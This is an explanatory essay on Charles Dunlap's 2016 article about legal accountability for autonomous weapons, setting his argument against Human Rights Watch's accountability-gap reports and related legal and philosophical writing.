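# Dunlap's "Accountability and Autonomous Weapons: Much Ado About Nothing?" (2016)

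## Autonomous weapons and the law on who answers for war crimes

Charles J. Dunlap Jr.'s *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2016) is an essay in volume 30 of the *Temple International & Comparative Law Journal* on the law of war, the rules on how states and armed groups may fight (also called international humanitarian law). Dunlap argues that nothing can guarantee that someone will answer for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon, but that existing law has enough tools to hold people responsible when appropriate. He concludes that the weapons are not unlawful, and that it is better to develop norms for controlling them than to try to ban them.

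The essay replies to *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report developed an argument from Human Rights Watch's earlier *Losing Humanity* (2012). The dispute is over whether autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, in which a weapon does unlawful harm and the law can hold no person responsible for it.

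Dunlap was deputy judge advocate general of the US Air Force, one of the service's most senior lawyers, and retired as a major general in 2010. He then joined Duke University's law school and later ran its Center on Law, Ethics and National Security.

Dunlap's essay was one of 13 articles in the *Temple International & Comparative Law Journal*'s Volume 30, Number 1 (Spring 2016), nearly all of them on autonomous weapons or autonomy in war. Rebecca Crootof wrote on what "meaningful human control" of a weapon should mean at a minimum, Kenneth Anderson asked why there was such a hurry to regulate these weapons but not cyber-weapons, and Paul Scharre called the choice between humans and automation a false one. The articles grew out of a one-day workshop at Temple's law school in the fall of 2015, co-sponsored by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Duncan Hollis, who hosted the workshop,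 described the articles in Temple Law's *Autonomous Legal Reasoning* (2016) as short and often provocative. Dunlap's essay fits that description. It is a polemic containing a legal argument that relies on definitions and doctrines his opponents also accept.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

American lawyers usually start from a definition in Pentagon policy. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means to use force against a target. When Dunlap wrote, the original version from November 2012 was in force, which said "human operator" instead of "operator" but meant the same thing. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, as the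 Washington think tank CSIS noted in *Defining Autonomy*.

Under the directive, a weapon's autonomy depends on who picks the target, not on whether anyone is on board. A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted drone such as the Reaper, chooses what to hit and fires, so the drone is classed as a remotely operated platform. A homing missile steers itself towards an enemy aircraft, but it is only semi-autonomous because a pilot selected that aircraft. A weapon is also semi-autonomous if a person selected a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so a munition launched to find and destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model, the area and the hour.

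The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, is an autonomous weapon by this definition. It is a radar-guided rapid-fire cannon that shoots at incoming missiles in the last seconds before they strike. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires by itself, since sailors would be too slow, while a crew member watches and can stop it. The directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Weapons of this kind that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attack, and fire at objects and not people, do not need the special approval by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, describes a similar case, the Army's Patriot air-defence system, which in automatic mode selects and attacks targets unless its operator aborts the launch.

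Writers often classify these arrangements by the human's place in a decision loop. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon attacks only what that person has selected, "on the loop" when the person supervises and can call a halt, and "out of the loop" when the weapon proceeds alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates autonomous weapons with the out-of-the-loop kind, although the directive's definition also includes supervised weapons. US policy prohibits neither. The difference matters considerably for accountability. A Phalanx operator who had time to stop a bad engagement and did nothing is an obvious person to question. If the weapon has flown out of radio contact or works faster than anyone can follow, no operator could have stopped it, and investigators have to look to whoever launched it or whoever gave the order.

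Nobody involved expects these weapons to work perfectly. The directive defines "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target. It lists coding errors, enemy jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure, and its stated aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level rather than the lowest possible level. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must use "appropriate care" and comply with the law of war.

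American diplomats also base their position at the UN talks on these weapons in Geneva on the directive. They tell other governments that accountability stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve the systems. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, traces that position through the negotiations. But a Pentagon directive is not a criminal statute, so even if officials declare that a commander remains responsible, a court still has to find an offence that the commander committed.

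### Soldiers, commanders and states

Two rules of the law of war come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires fighters to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attacker may therefore foresee some civilian deaths and still act lawfully, so civilian deaths alone do not prove a crime or even a breach of the law.

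A breach of the law of war is a war crime only if the person responsible had a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. Suppose two artillery crews each kill twenty people in a market. One crew knew the market was full of civilians and aimed at it. The other aimed at an ammunition depot, but a faulty fuse sent the shell astray. On these facts, only the first crew committed a war crime.

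The mental state required for a conviction depends on the court and the treaty. The Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge by default. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, refers to attacks made "wilfully", and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read that word to include recklessness, which means consciously accepting a risk of harm. Negligence, failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice, is generally not enough to convict the person who made the attack.

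Direct responsibility is the simplest kind of criminal liability, and it applies to anyone who commits a crime or orders one. A soldier who shoots a prisoner is directly responsible, and so is the captain who ordered the shooting. Rank makes no difference, and the prosecution must prove the mental element for each of them.

Command responsibility is the criminal liability of a superior for crimes that subordinates committed and the superior did not order. Additional Protocol I deals with it in two articles. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, report or punish those that happen, and make sure their troops know the rules. Under Article 86, superiors do not escape responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or should have known from the information they had, and did not take the feasible steps in their power to prevent or repress it.

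Article 28 of the Rome Statute restates this as a rule of criminal law, and lawyers usually break the doctrine into three elements:

- The superior had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime. This means a real ability to prevent or punish what they did; a higher rank is not enough.
- The superior knew that they were committing crimes or were about to, or should have known it in the circumstances.
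- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, or to punish them or refer them for investigation.

The phrase "should have known" brings something close to negligence into a body of law that otherwise has little room for it. Miller describes a duty to seek out reasonably available information, so a commander cannot excuse himself by citing assurances he should have known were unreliable. She adds that the doctrine applies at every level of command, up to the civilian leadership of the armed forces. A commander controls an operation as a whole, through rules of engagement, limits of time and area, and lists of places that no one may attack, and the doctrine does not require control over each shot.

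The Čelebići case illustrates both direct and command responsibility. In 1992 Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces held Bosnian Serb prisoners in a camp at Čelebići, in central Bosnia, where guards beat, tortured and killed some of them. In 1998 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Esad Landžo, a guard, as directly responsible for killings and torture he had carried out himself. It convicted Zdravko Mucić, the camp's commander, largely for what the guards had done, because he had authority over them, knew how they were treating the prisoners, and did not stop or punish them. The judges acquitted a third defendant, Zejnil Delalić, a military figure of some importance in the area, because the prosecution had not shown that he controlled the camp and its guards.

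Mucić was liable for the killings because he failed to act, and his liability did not depend on proof that he wanted any prisoner dead. His failure was criminal only because the guards, who had the necessary state of mind, had committed crimes that he could have prevented or punished. Command responsibility requires one person who commits a crime and another who lets it happen. The doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a machine can kill a prisoner but cannot commit a crime in the sense that Landžo did.

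The United States is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 but not to much of this other treaty law. It signed Additional Protocol I in 1977 but has never ratified it, although, as Miller notes, it supports many of its provisions as customary law or as long-standing American practice. It signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but told the United Nations in 2002 that it did not intend to become a party. Article 28 of the statute therefore does not bind it, and American troops accused of crimes normally face an American court-martial.

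Command responsibility has a precedent in American law, however. In 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to set aside the conviction of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military commission had sentenced to death for failing to control Japanese troops in the Philippines. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists the doctrine among the rules of customary law, which bind states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

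State responsibility is the duty of a state, as distinct from any individual, to answer for its breaches of international law and repair them. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation if it breaks the law of war. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, contains this rule, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats it. A claimant against a state does not generally have to prove that a particular soldier is guilty. But no one goes to prison as a result of such a claim, and the injured side has to find a forum that can hear it or a government willing to settle it.

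### The weapons review

The weapons review takes place before any harm occurs, while all these forms of responsibility operate afterward. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon that would be unlawful in every circumstance should never enter service, but one that would be unlawful only in some may do so with conditions, such as a ban on its use in towns.

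Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that Article 36 prescribes no particular procedure, so a standing committee or a single official may do the review. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons at all.

The United States is one of them. It reviews weapons under Defense Department policy rather than Article 36, which it has expressly said it does not regard as customary law. Directive 3000.09 builds on that policy. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that a legal review is complete and that training and doctrine are in place for operators and commanders to understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's senior-approval requirements in cases of urgent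 military need.

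## Human Rights Watch's case that no one would be held responsible

Human Rights Watch first made the argument in November 2012, in the final chapter of *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report calling for a ban on "killer robots". Most of the report concerns whether such weapons could obey the law of war at all. The final chapter presents accountability as another protection for civilians that the weapons would weaken. Human Rights Watch (2012) warned in the accompanying press release that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would make the law less of a deterrent to future violations.

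Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons more narrowly than the Pentagon does. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" means one that selects and attacks targets with no human input, or with supervision too limited to make a practical difference. The Phalanx gun is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but Human Rights Watch considers it only a precursor.

Human Rights Watch considered blaming the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot, but saw "no fair and effective way" to assign legal responsibility to any of them. A programmer cannot predict everything an autonomous machine will do, so blame would be fair only for negligence. A manufacturer that had to pay for every unlawful killing would probably never sell the weapon, and civilians displaced by war could not realistically sue a foreign company. Victims would get little satisfaction from seeing a robot reprogrammed.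 Human Rights Watch also objected that punishing people would not deter the robots. This is the weakest point in the chapter, since the law aims to deter the people who decide whether to launch them.

In 2012, Human Rights Watch made a large exception for commanders. It wrote that command responsibility "would likely apply" if a commander knew beforehand that the weapon might unlawfully attack civilians and recklessly deployed it anyway. The accountability gap for commanders was therefore limited to those who had no warning, or who saw the danger only after launch, when it was too late to reprogram the weapon.

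Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (May 2014) tied the accountability gap to the human right to a remedy. *Mind the Gap* (April 2015) deals almost entirely with accountability and drops the 2012 report's exception for reckless commanders. Bonnie Docherty, who worked for Human Rights Watch and taught at Harvard's clinic, was the main writer of the 2012 and 2015 reports.

### Criminal liability, candidate by candidate

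A crime requires a prohibited act and a guilty mind. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine could commit the act, such as shooting a soldier who is surrendering, but cannot intend anything. International courts also try only human beings. Human Rights Watch quotes the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities", and adds that robots are not men. It also argues that a machine can neither suffer from a sentence nor learn from it.

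Human Rights Watch uses "criminal act" for anything an autonomous weapon does that would be a crime if a person did it with intent. The term can mislead, because a human soldier who shot someone in an honest mistake generally wouldn't have committed a war crime either, and people wouldn't usually call that a gap in the law.

Human Rights Watch holds that the person who launches the weapon is directly responsible only if they deployed it intending to commit a crime, such as the wilful killing of civilians. The result is the same whether a court thinks of the machine as a soldier, whose commander never ordered the unlawful attack, or as a tool, whose operator probably did not foresee what it would do. Human Rights Watch applies the same analysis to programmers and manufacturers, who may know even less about the battlefield. Even where somebody did intend a crime, the operator and the programmers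 could each blame the other.

In 2015, Human Rights Watch required a more culpable state of mind for criminal responsibility than the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which accepted recklessness. Human Rights Watch had itself accepted in 2012 that a reckless commander could be convicted, but its 2015 report omits this possibility with very little explanation.

Command responsibility looks more promising, because a weapon that picks its own targets resembles a subordinate. But a robot cannot commit the underlying crime that the doctrine requires, so Human Rights Watch concludes that command responsibility "would never be available". It then considers how a prosecution would go if the robot's act were enough, and still expects the commander to escape responsibility in most cases.

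One reason is that a commander would know of an unlawful attack in advance only if the weapon communicated its target beforehand, and a weapon that did this and waited for a veto would not be fully autonomous. The prosecution would therefore have to show that the commander had reason to know. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's case law, this requires information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and a commander who merely failed to look is not liable. Human Rights Watch leaves open whether one robot's mistaking a farmer for a fighter would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same software, and whether it would also warn them that the robot may misjudge proportionality. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is stricter on commanders.

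The commander must also have been able to prevent the crime or punish it, and nobody can punish a robot. Prevention may fail because the weapon acts faster than a person can, or because communications have broken down. Human Rights Watch acknowledges in a footnote that a commander could decline to launch the weapon, but answers that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would sacrifice the advantages of having it. That may be so, but the commander has the most control at launch, and Dunlap looks for responsibility there.

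Human Rights Watch's best point concerns attacks that happen before the commander has any warning. When a human soldier murders a prisoner, a court can convict the soldier even if the commander suspected nothing. With a fully autonomous weapon, there is no soldier to convict. Until something alerts the commander, the weapon could repeat the same unlawful attack several times, and no one would be criminally liable for any of them. Human Rights Watch calls the time before that alert an "accountability-free period". This difference between a weapon and a soldier is real and does not depend on any fine point of doctrine.

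### Civil claims in American courts

Civil law seems to suit the problem better, since a plaintiff can win by proving negligence without proving intent. Human Rights Watch tests this idea on the United States, reasoning that American courts are unusually friendly to plaintiffs, so victims who could not win there would be unlikely to win elsewhere.

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave that consent for many claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act, but it made exceptions. Three of them together cover almost any use of a weapon in war:

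- Claims about policy decisions, which would probably include the choice of a weapon's design and the decision to use it in a particular place.
- Claims arising from the combat activities of the armed forces in wartime. Courts have applied this to undeclared conflicts too.
- Claims arising in a foreign country, even if American officials planned the operation at home.

The families of the people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 lost their lawsuit because of the exception for combat. The cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down the passenger airliner in 1988, killing 290. A federal appeals court held that the families could not sue the government and that the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence system was also immune. The case shows how hard it is to sue over any killing in combat, but it is weak evidence about autonomy because people on the Vincennes decided to fire.

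Military contractors have a further defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor is not liable for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor did not hide a danger it knew about. The defence does not cover designs that officials approved without real review or products they bought off the shelf. Human Rights Watch expects armed forces to be closely involved in designing autonomous weapons, so the defence would protect most manufacturers.

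Even without immunity, victims would have to prove that the product was defective. A manufacturing defect means that an item did not perform as designed. Under one doctrine, a court can infer a defect from the failure alone, as when a car's brakes fail, because properly made brakes do not fail. A court cannot draw that inference when a weapon kills civilians, since the law of war permits some civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as intended. Courts also appear not to have applied this doctrine to software.

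A product has a design defect if its design was unreasonably dangerous. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect, but they have found even cruise control too complicated for that test. Others weigh the product's risks against its benefits and against safer alternatives. A new kind of weapon would have few alternatives to compare it with, and the manufacturer could argue that it protects friendly troops. The victims would need expert witnesses for all of this, and the government might well respond that the technology is a state secret.

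### From the gap to a ban

A no-fault scheme would avoid most of these difficulties. Victims would show that the weapon had harmed them, and the government that used it would pay, much as existing schemes compensate people injured by vaccines. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this. It also objects in principle that compensation differs from accountability, because a payment made without a finding of fault does not establish that anyone was to blame.

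Human Rights Watch bases its objection on two main purposes of accountability. It argues that punishment deters both the offender and others who see what happened, and that retribution lets victims know that someone wronged them and that their lives counted. It considers compensation valuable but no substitute for either. It adds that the law requires accountability, since the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches and human rights treaties give victims a right to a remedy. The duty to prosecute supports its case less than it seems to, because a grave breach has its own mental element. If nobody acted with the required state of mind, there may be no grave breach to prosecute.

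These arguments concern individuals and companies. Human Rights Watch accepts that responsibility could fall "relatively easily" on the state that used the weapon, but it sets state responsibility aside because its subject is personal accountability, which punishes a particular offender. Readers who think state liability is an adequate answer to unintended harm will find the gap much smaller.

Human Rights Watch argues for banning autonomous weapons rather than restricting them to places with no civilians. It cites the history of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Their defenders used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies went on to use them widely in populated areas. Human Rights Watch expects the same of autonomous weapons once armies have them, and it fears that repressive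 governments and armed groups would ignore any restrictions. It argues that a ban would be easier to enforce and would stigmatise the weapons even among states that refused to join.

That is a serious argument about regulation, but it does not connect the legal analysis to the recommendation. The analysis is meant to establish that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees adequate accountability", and the recommendation is that states should eliminate the gap "by adopting an international ban". The recommendation follows only if a weapon is intolerable unless the law can guarantee that someone will answer for the unlawful harm it does. Human Rights Watch comes closest to defending this premise when it writes that someone should be accountable because the robots "would be designed to kill". Rifles are designed to kill too, and no legal system guarantees a conviction for every unlawful shooting.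 In its conclusion, Human Rights Watch is more careful and says only that the gap adds to the wider case for a ban, but Dunlap attacks the stronger version of the argument.

### Whether anyone could fairly be blamed

A moral argument underlies the legal one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made it in *Killer Robots* (2007), five years before Human Rights Watch took up the subject. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine does this for a reason, perhaps that prisoners would be too hard to guard, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, since otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin.

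Sparrow argues that nobody can be held responsible in this case. Blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. The commanding officer's order did not determine what the machine chose to do. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who can act for themselves but are not fully responsible for their actions, and whom their commanders do not fully control. Either no one is held responsible for the deaths, or an officer is blamed for something he or she could not control.

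Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy means only that it is sometimes unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who gives the order is responsible for the shells that go astray. Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that choose in some fuller sense, with something like beliefs and values of their own. In 2015 Human Rights Watch cited Sparrow while insisting that the weapons would have no intentions of their own. Such a weapon looks closer to the artillery than to the aircraft in Sparrow's example.

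Kevin Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that even a clever weapon is a tool, and that soldiers and their commanders have always shared the blame for wrongful killing. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old Iraqi girl and killed her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that Green's superiors deserve blame of their own for leaving him in combat. A commander who deploys a machine that cannot distinguish lawful targets from other people is in much the same position.

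On this view, a commander has a duty to use a limited weapon only where it can reasonably be expected to do no wrong. Schieman cites the US Navy's Captor, a mine from the late 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Officers could not control which sounds triggered it, but they chose where and when to lay it. Sparrow worries that this is unfair to commanders. Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden.

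This works well against Sparrow but less well against Human Rights Watch, because Green gave his superiors plenty of warning, and the hard case is a weapon that goes wrong without any. Schieman is also writing mainly about moral blame. He acknowledges that American military law has no specific provision for prosecuting commanders for their subordinates' crimes, and that such prosecutions may be difficult in practice.

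### The argument in 2025

Human Rights Watch makes the argument again in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), also written with Harvard's clinic. The 2025 report presents the accountability gap as one of six human rights problems and argues that it would violate the right to a remedy. It now covers policing as well as war, and it gives more weight to deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence, because nobody can fully trace how such a system reaches a decision. An operator who cannot understand the weapon can hardly predict what it will do. The report also raises a new concern that shifting liability to programmers and manufacturers might lead operators to use the weapons more freely, believing that someone else would be held liable.

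The 2025 text is milder on command responsibility than the 2015 one. Human Rights Watch calls the doctrine "ill suited" to these weapons, citing the difficulty of foreseeing, preventing and punishing what they do. In that discussion it does not use the argument that seemed decisive in 2015, that a robot cannot commit an underlying crime.

Human Rights Watch has also changed the remedy it proposes. It now wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and would regulate the rest. At least 129 countries support negotiating a treaty like this. The prohibition on weapons without meaningful human control is close to the ban the group wanted in 2015, but it now accepts that some autonomous weapons may stay in service under regulation. The rules could limit where and for how long a weapon operates, and require operators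 to understand how it works. Dunlap would ask for a similar understanding from anyone who activates one.

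## Dunlap's case that existing law is enough

Dunlap's claims are independent of each other. He argues first that a weapon can be lawful even if no court could convict anyone for what it does. A reader could agree with that and still doubt that existing law has enough tools to hold people responsible, or want a treaty against the weapons.

Dunlap defended the position of his 2016 essay again in April 2018, during the week of a UN meeting on autonomous weapons. His post *Autonomous weapons and the law*, on his blog Lawfire, discusses two events he had just attended, a debate with Rebecca Crootof at Yale and a panel at the Brookings Institution. The post is blunter than the essay's abstract and gives more of his reasons for opposing a ban.

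### Lawful weapons and unlawful uses

His first claim is that being able to hold individuals criminally accountable "is not a prerequisite" for finding a weapon lawful. He bases this on the prohibitions in international law that reviewers apply in a weapons review under Article 36. They check whether the weapon causes suffering that serves no military purpose, whether it is indiscriminate by nature (nobody can aim it at a military target or limit its effects), and whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon outright. None of these tests concerns whom a court could convict afterwards.

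Having someone to prosecute does not make a weapon lawful. If a general ordered a nerve gas attack, prosecutors would have an obvious defendant, but nerve gas would still be unlawful.

Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, had already drawn a related distinction in a reply to *Losing Humanity*, between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of lawful weapons (Schmitt 2013). A soldier who murders a civilian with a rifle is using a lawful weapon unlawfully, while a biological weapon is unlawful even if an army uses it only against enemy troops. Schmitt accused Human Rights Watch of confusing the two, as he thought critics of the armed Predator drone had done before, and called much of its report "either counter-factual or counter-normative". He cited Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, for the view that indiscriminate use of a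 weapon in one battle does not make the weapon itself illegal.

Schmitt also dealt briefly with accountability, arguing that somebody has to program the weapon, and that a person who programs it to commit war crimes is responsible for them. So is a superior who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing. That is correct, but it covers only cases in which somebody meant the weapon to do wrong, and Human Rights Watch is mostly worried about cases in which nobody did.

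The distinction between weapons and their uses is still in dispute. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) applies it to two common objections to autonomous weapons. One concerns fighters who are out of action because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. The other is that autonomous weapons are so unpredictable that they must be indiscriminate. The article replies that the principle of distinction is at its core a rule about how people use weapons.

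That answer has a limit, because unpredictability is a matter of degree. If a weapon were so erratic that no one could direct it at a military target anywhere, it would be indiscriminate by nature, and competent reviewers ought to reject it. Dunlap would presumably agree, since he insists that somebody must demonstrate before deployment that an autonomous weapon can consistently operate lawfully.

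Dunlap is right about the law as it stands. Human Rights Watch could object that Article 36 refers to the whole of international law, including duties to prosecute grave breaches and to give victims a remedy. But those duties concern what states must do after a violation, and it would be a stretch to read them as prohibiting a type of weapon.

Even if Dunlap shows that a gap in accountability does not make autonomous weapons unlawful, that does not settle whether the gap is a good reason to ban them. *Mind the Gap* asks states to adopt a new prohibition, and states can ban a weapon that is lawful today. Before the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, no general rule outlawed them, and armies all over the world used them. The campaign for that treaty did not need to show that mines were already illegal.

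### Tools without a guarantee

Human Rights Watch had complained that the law does not guarantee accountability. Dunlap responds that no one can guarantee accountability for anything that happens in war, so the lack of a guarantee is no more a reason to condemn autonomous weapons than to condemn artillery. He asks instead whether the law has tools that people can use "when appropriate", and concludes that it does because autonomous weapons "are not somehow exempted" from the legal regimes that govern other weapons.

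The essay's abstract refers to "sufficient legal tools", which is a broader claim than saying that command responsibility would work. Much of the dispute has been about command responsibility, and the objection that a robot cannot commit the underlying crime is a serious one there. But a prosecutor can also charge the person who launched the weapon as directly responsible, armed forces can discipline an officer for carelessness that would not amount to a war crime, and a state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. If Dunlap's claim is about all of the law's tools together, Human Rights Watch cannot refute it by showing that one of them fails.

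Dunlap wrote in 2018 that there was almost a "universal consensus" that the existing law of war could accommodate autonomous weapons. The states in the UN talks agreed on something close to this in 2019, when they adopted guiding principles. The first is that international humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones. But a state can accept that the law applies and still think more rules are needed, and many of the governments that endorsed the principle also want a treaty.

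The argument about guarantees has a more serious weakness. Pointing out that trials of soldiers with rifles sometimes fail too doesn't answer Human Rights Watch's objection. When those soldiers escape punishment, it is often because witnesses have disappeared or the army has protected them. Human Rights Watch describes a different failure, in which investigators establish every fact about an unlawful killing and still find no one with a guilty mind.

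The law's record with ordinary weapons is not especially reassuring either, as the failed lawsuit over Iran Air Flight 655 shows. Anyone who calls the existing legal tools "sufficient" has to explain what they are sufficient for, and a critic could reply that armies should not add the harder cases raised by autonomous weapons to a system that already handles easier ones badly.

### The standard for activation

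Dunlap argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must have a reasonable understanding of it and be able to reasonably anticipate that it will comply with the law of war "under the circumstances". He calls this the "fundamental proposition" behind the several ways of holding people accountable.

A munition might be designed to search for and attack any tank of a particular model, with a manual warning that it sometimes mistakes large farm machines for tanks. An officer who launches it without reading the manual does not reasonably understand the weapon. An officer who has read the manual but launches it over farmland at harvest time understands it well enough, but cannot reasonably anticipate that it will hit only tanks. An officer who has read the manual and launches it at an armoured column in an empty desert has met the standard, even if the munition then turns around and destroys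 a bus because of a fault that no test had revealed.

"Reasonable" has a fairly definite meaning here. Dunlap draws on the rule of proportionality and an article on it by Ian Henderson and Kate Reece, who conclude that the law holds an attacker to the standard of a "reasonable military commander", and that a civilian who used the weapon would be held to the same standard. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar test in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties, so an officer who ignored the manual could not plead ignorance.

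The standard covers part of the accountability-free period that Human Rights Watch described, because it depends on what the person who launched the weapon knew beforehand. Once it is known that the munition has attacked a tractor, the next officer to launch one has to take that into account. But if a single munition, or a swarm under a single command, makes the same mistake five times in one mission, the standard applies to all five attacks only if the launch itself was unreasonable.

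The standard for activation also focuses on one person, the officer who activates the weapon. That officer seldom knows more about it than the testers, the manufacturer and the reviewing lawyers have passed on. If the officer relied on an incorrect statement in the manual that the munition never confuses tractors with tanks, the officer probably acted reasonably, and the fault lies with people who did not activate the weapon. Those people may be liable under some other rule, but not under the standard for activation.

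Falling short of the standard is not automatically a crime either. A prosecutor would need an offence that covers the conduct, and Dunlap disagrees with the Cornell law professor Jens David Ohlin about how well international criminal law can provide one.

The standard is hardest to meet for weapons that learn. Dunlap reserves the term "fully autonomous" for systems that use machine learning and artificial neural networks, which he said in 2018 did not yet exist. He classes even the Phalanx gun as semi-autonomous, because sailors supervise it and it attacks only the kinds of target that people have identified for it. His definition is much narrower than the Pentagon's, and it covers the weapons that are hardest to understand. An officer can study how a Phalanx behaves, but it is less clear what would count as a reasonable understanding of a neural network, particularly one that keeps learning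 after testing.

Dunlap acknowledges that it will be a "clearly difficult task" to show that a learning weapon can operate lawfully every time. He treats it as a challenge for engineers to build "appropriate" human judgement into such a weapon, as Pentagon policy requires. Taken strictly, his standard would keep some of these weapons out of use, because nobody may activate a weapon if nobody can reasonably anticipate what it will do. For the least predictable weapons, his position could therefore have much the same effect as a ban until testing improves, although he presents it as the alternative to one.

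### Norms or a ban

Dunlap calls efforts to ban autonomous weapons "profoundly ill-conceived and, frankly, pointless". He wants governments to instead develop norms for engineering and testing, so that the weapons comply with the law of war at least as well as people do. This test is comparative, so a weapon that made some unlawful attacks could pass it if soldiers doing the same job made as many.

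Dunlap objects in general to rules written for a particular technology. Such a rule captures the technology at one "snapshot" in time, and may have unintended or even counterproductive effects as the science advances. The objection has some merit, because a government can rewrite its own policy, as the Pentagon has done with its directive, but a treaty may take decades to amend. Still, some narrow bans have lasted. In 1995 states prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had put them into wide use. That rule has not become outdated, probably because it describes what the weapon does to its victims and says little about how the laser works. A treaty against autonomous weapons that target people could be written the same way. Norms for testing neural networks, however, would be highly specific to one technology.

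Dunlap's other legal worry is that too many governments would like to believe there is a gap in the law. If respected lawyers announce that existing law cannot handle autonomous weapons, those governments may take that as permission. He mentions that China had declined to clarify how it thought the law on the use of force applied to cyber warfare, which is a reasonable example of a state that benefits from leaving the law vague. His second example is weaker. General Valery Gerasimov, then chief of the Russian general staff, had said that an enemy's economy and state administration would face immediate destruction in a future war. Dunlap remarks that Gerasimov was either unaware of the principle of distinction or ignoring it. But distinction is among the clearest rules in the law of war, so disregarding it doesn't depend on a gap in the law.

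Dunlap's other arguments against a ban are military. He considers the weapons inevitable because future battles may move too fast for human decisions. He quotes John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain on how speed and fatigue limit human judgement. They call this kind of fighting "hyperwar". He also cites James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, who expected that America would try to keep people involved but that its adversaries might not. Dunlap thinks autonomous weapons might also protect civilians better, since they could have superior sensors and would not feel exhaustion or hatred. He adds that banning a weapon may not save lives if armies then use something cruder.

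Dunlap's forecast that states would break a ban because of the pressure to act at machine speed weakens the case for his own proposal. If the pressure is that strong, it is hard to see why states would wait for thorough testing. He hopes private industry will help, since companies will put neural networks in many civilian products and will have to learn how to check them. He suggests that lawyers for injured customers can encourage this work, and the military could then borrow the methods. But civilian products seldom face an enemy who is trying to fool them, and weapons makers have much less to fear from lawsuits because of the immunities that Human Rights Watch described.

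Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, put the opposing case in the Brookings lecture that Dunlap was there to discuss. She returned to it in 2023 in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, which contrasts a realist view with one based on the rule of law. The paper aims to explain why people support a ban, not to reconcile the two camps. She argues that the weapons are already unlawful and immoral to use. Programmers cannot predict what a learning system will learn, she says, so nobody can know when they deploy it whether it will respect the law. Even if they could know this, she argues, killing by machine would be an affront to human dignity. She adds that an express ban would publicise the danger.

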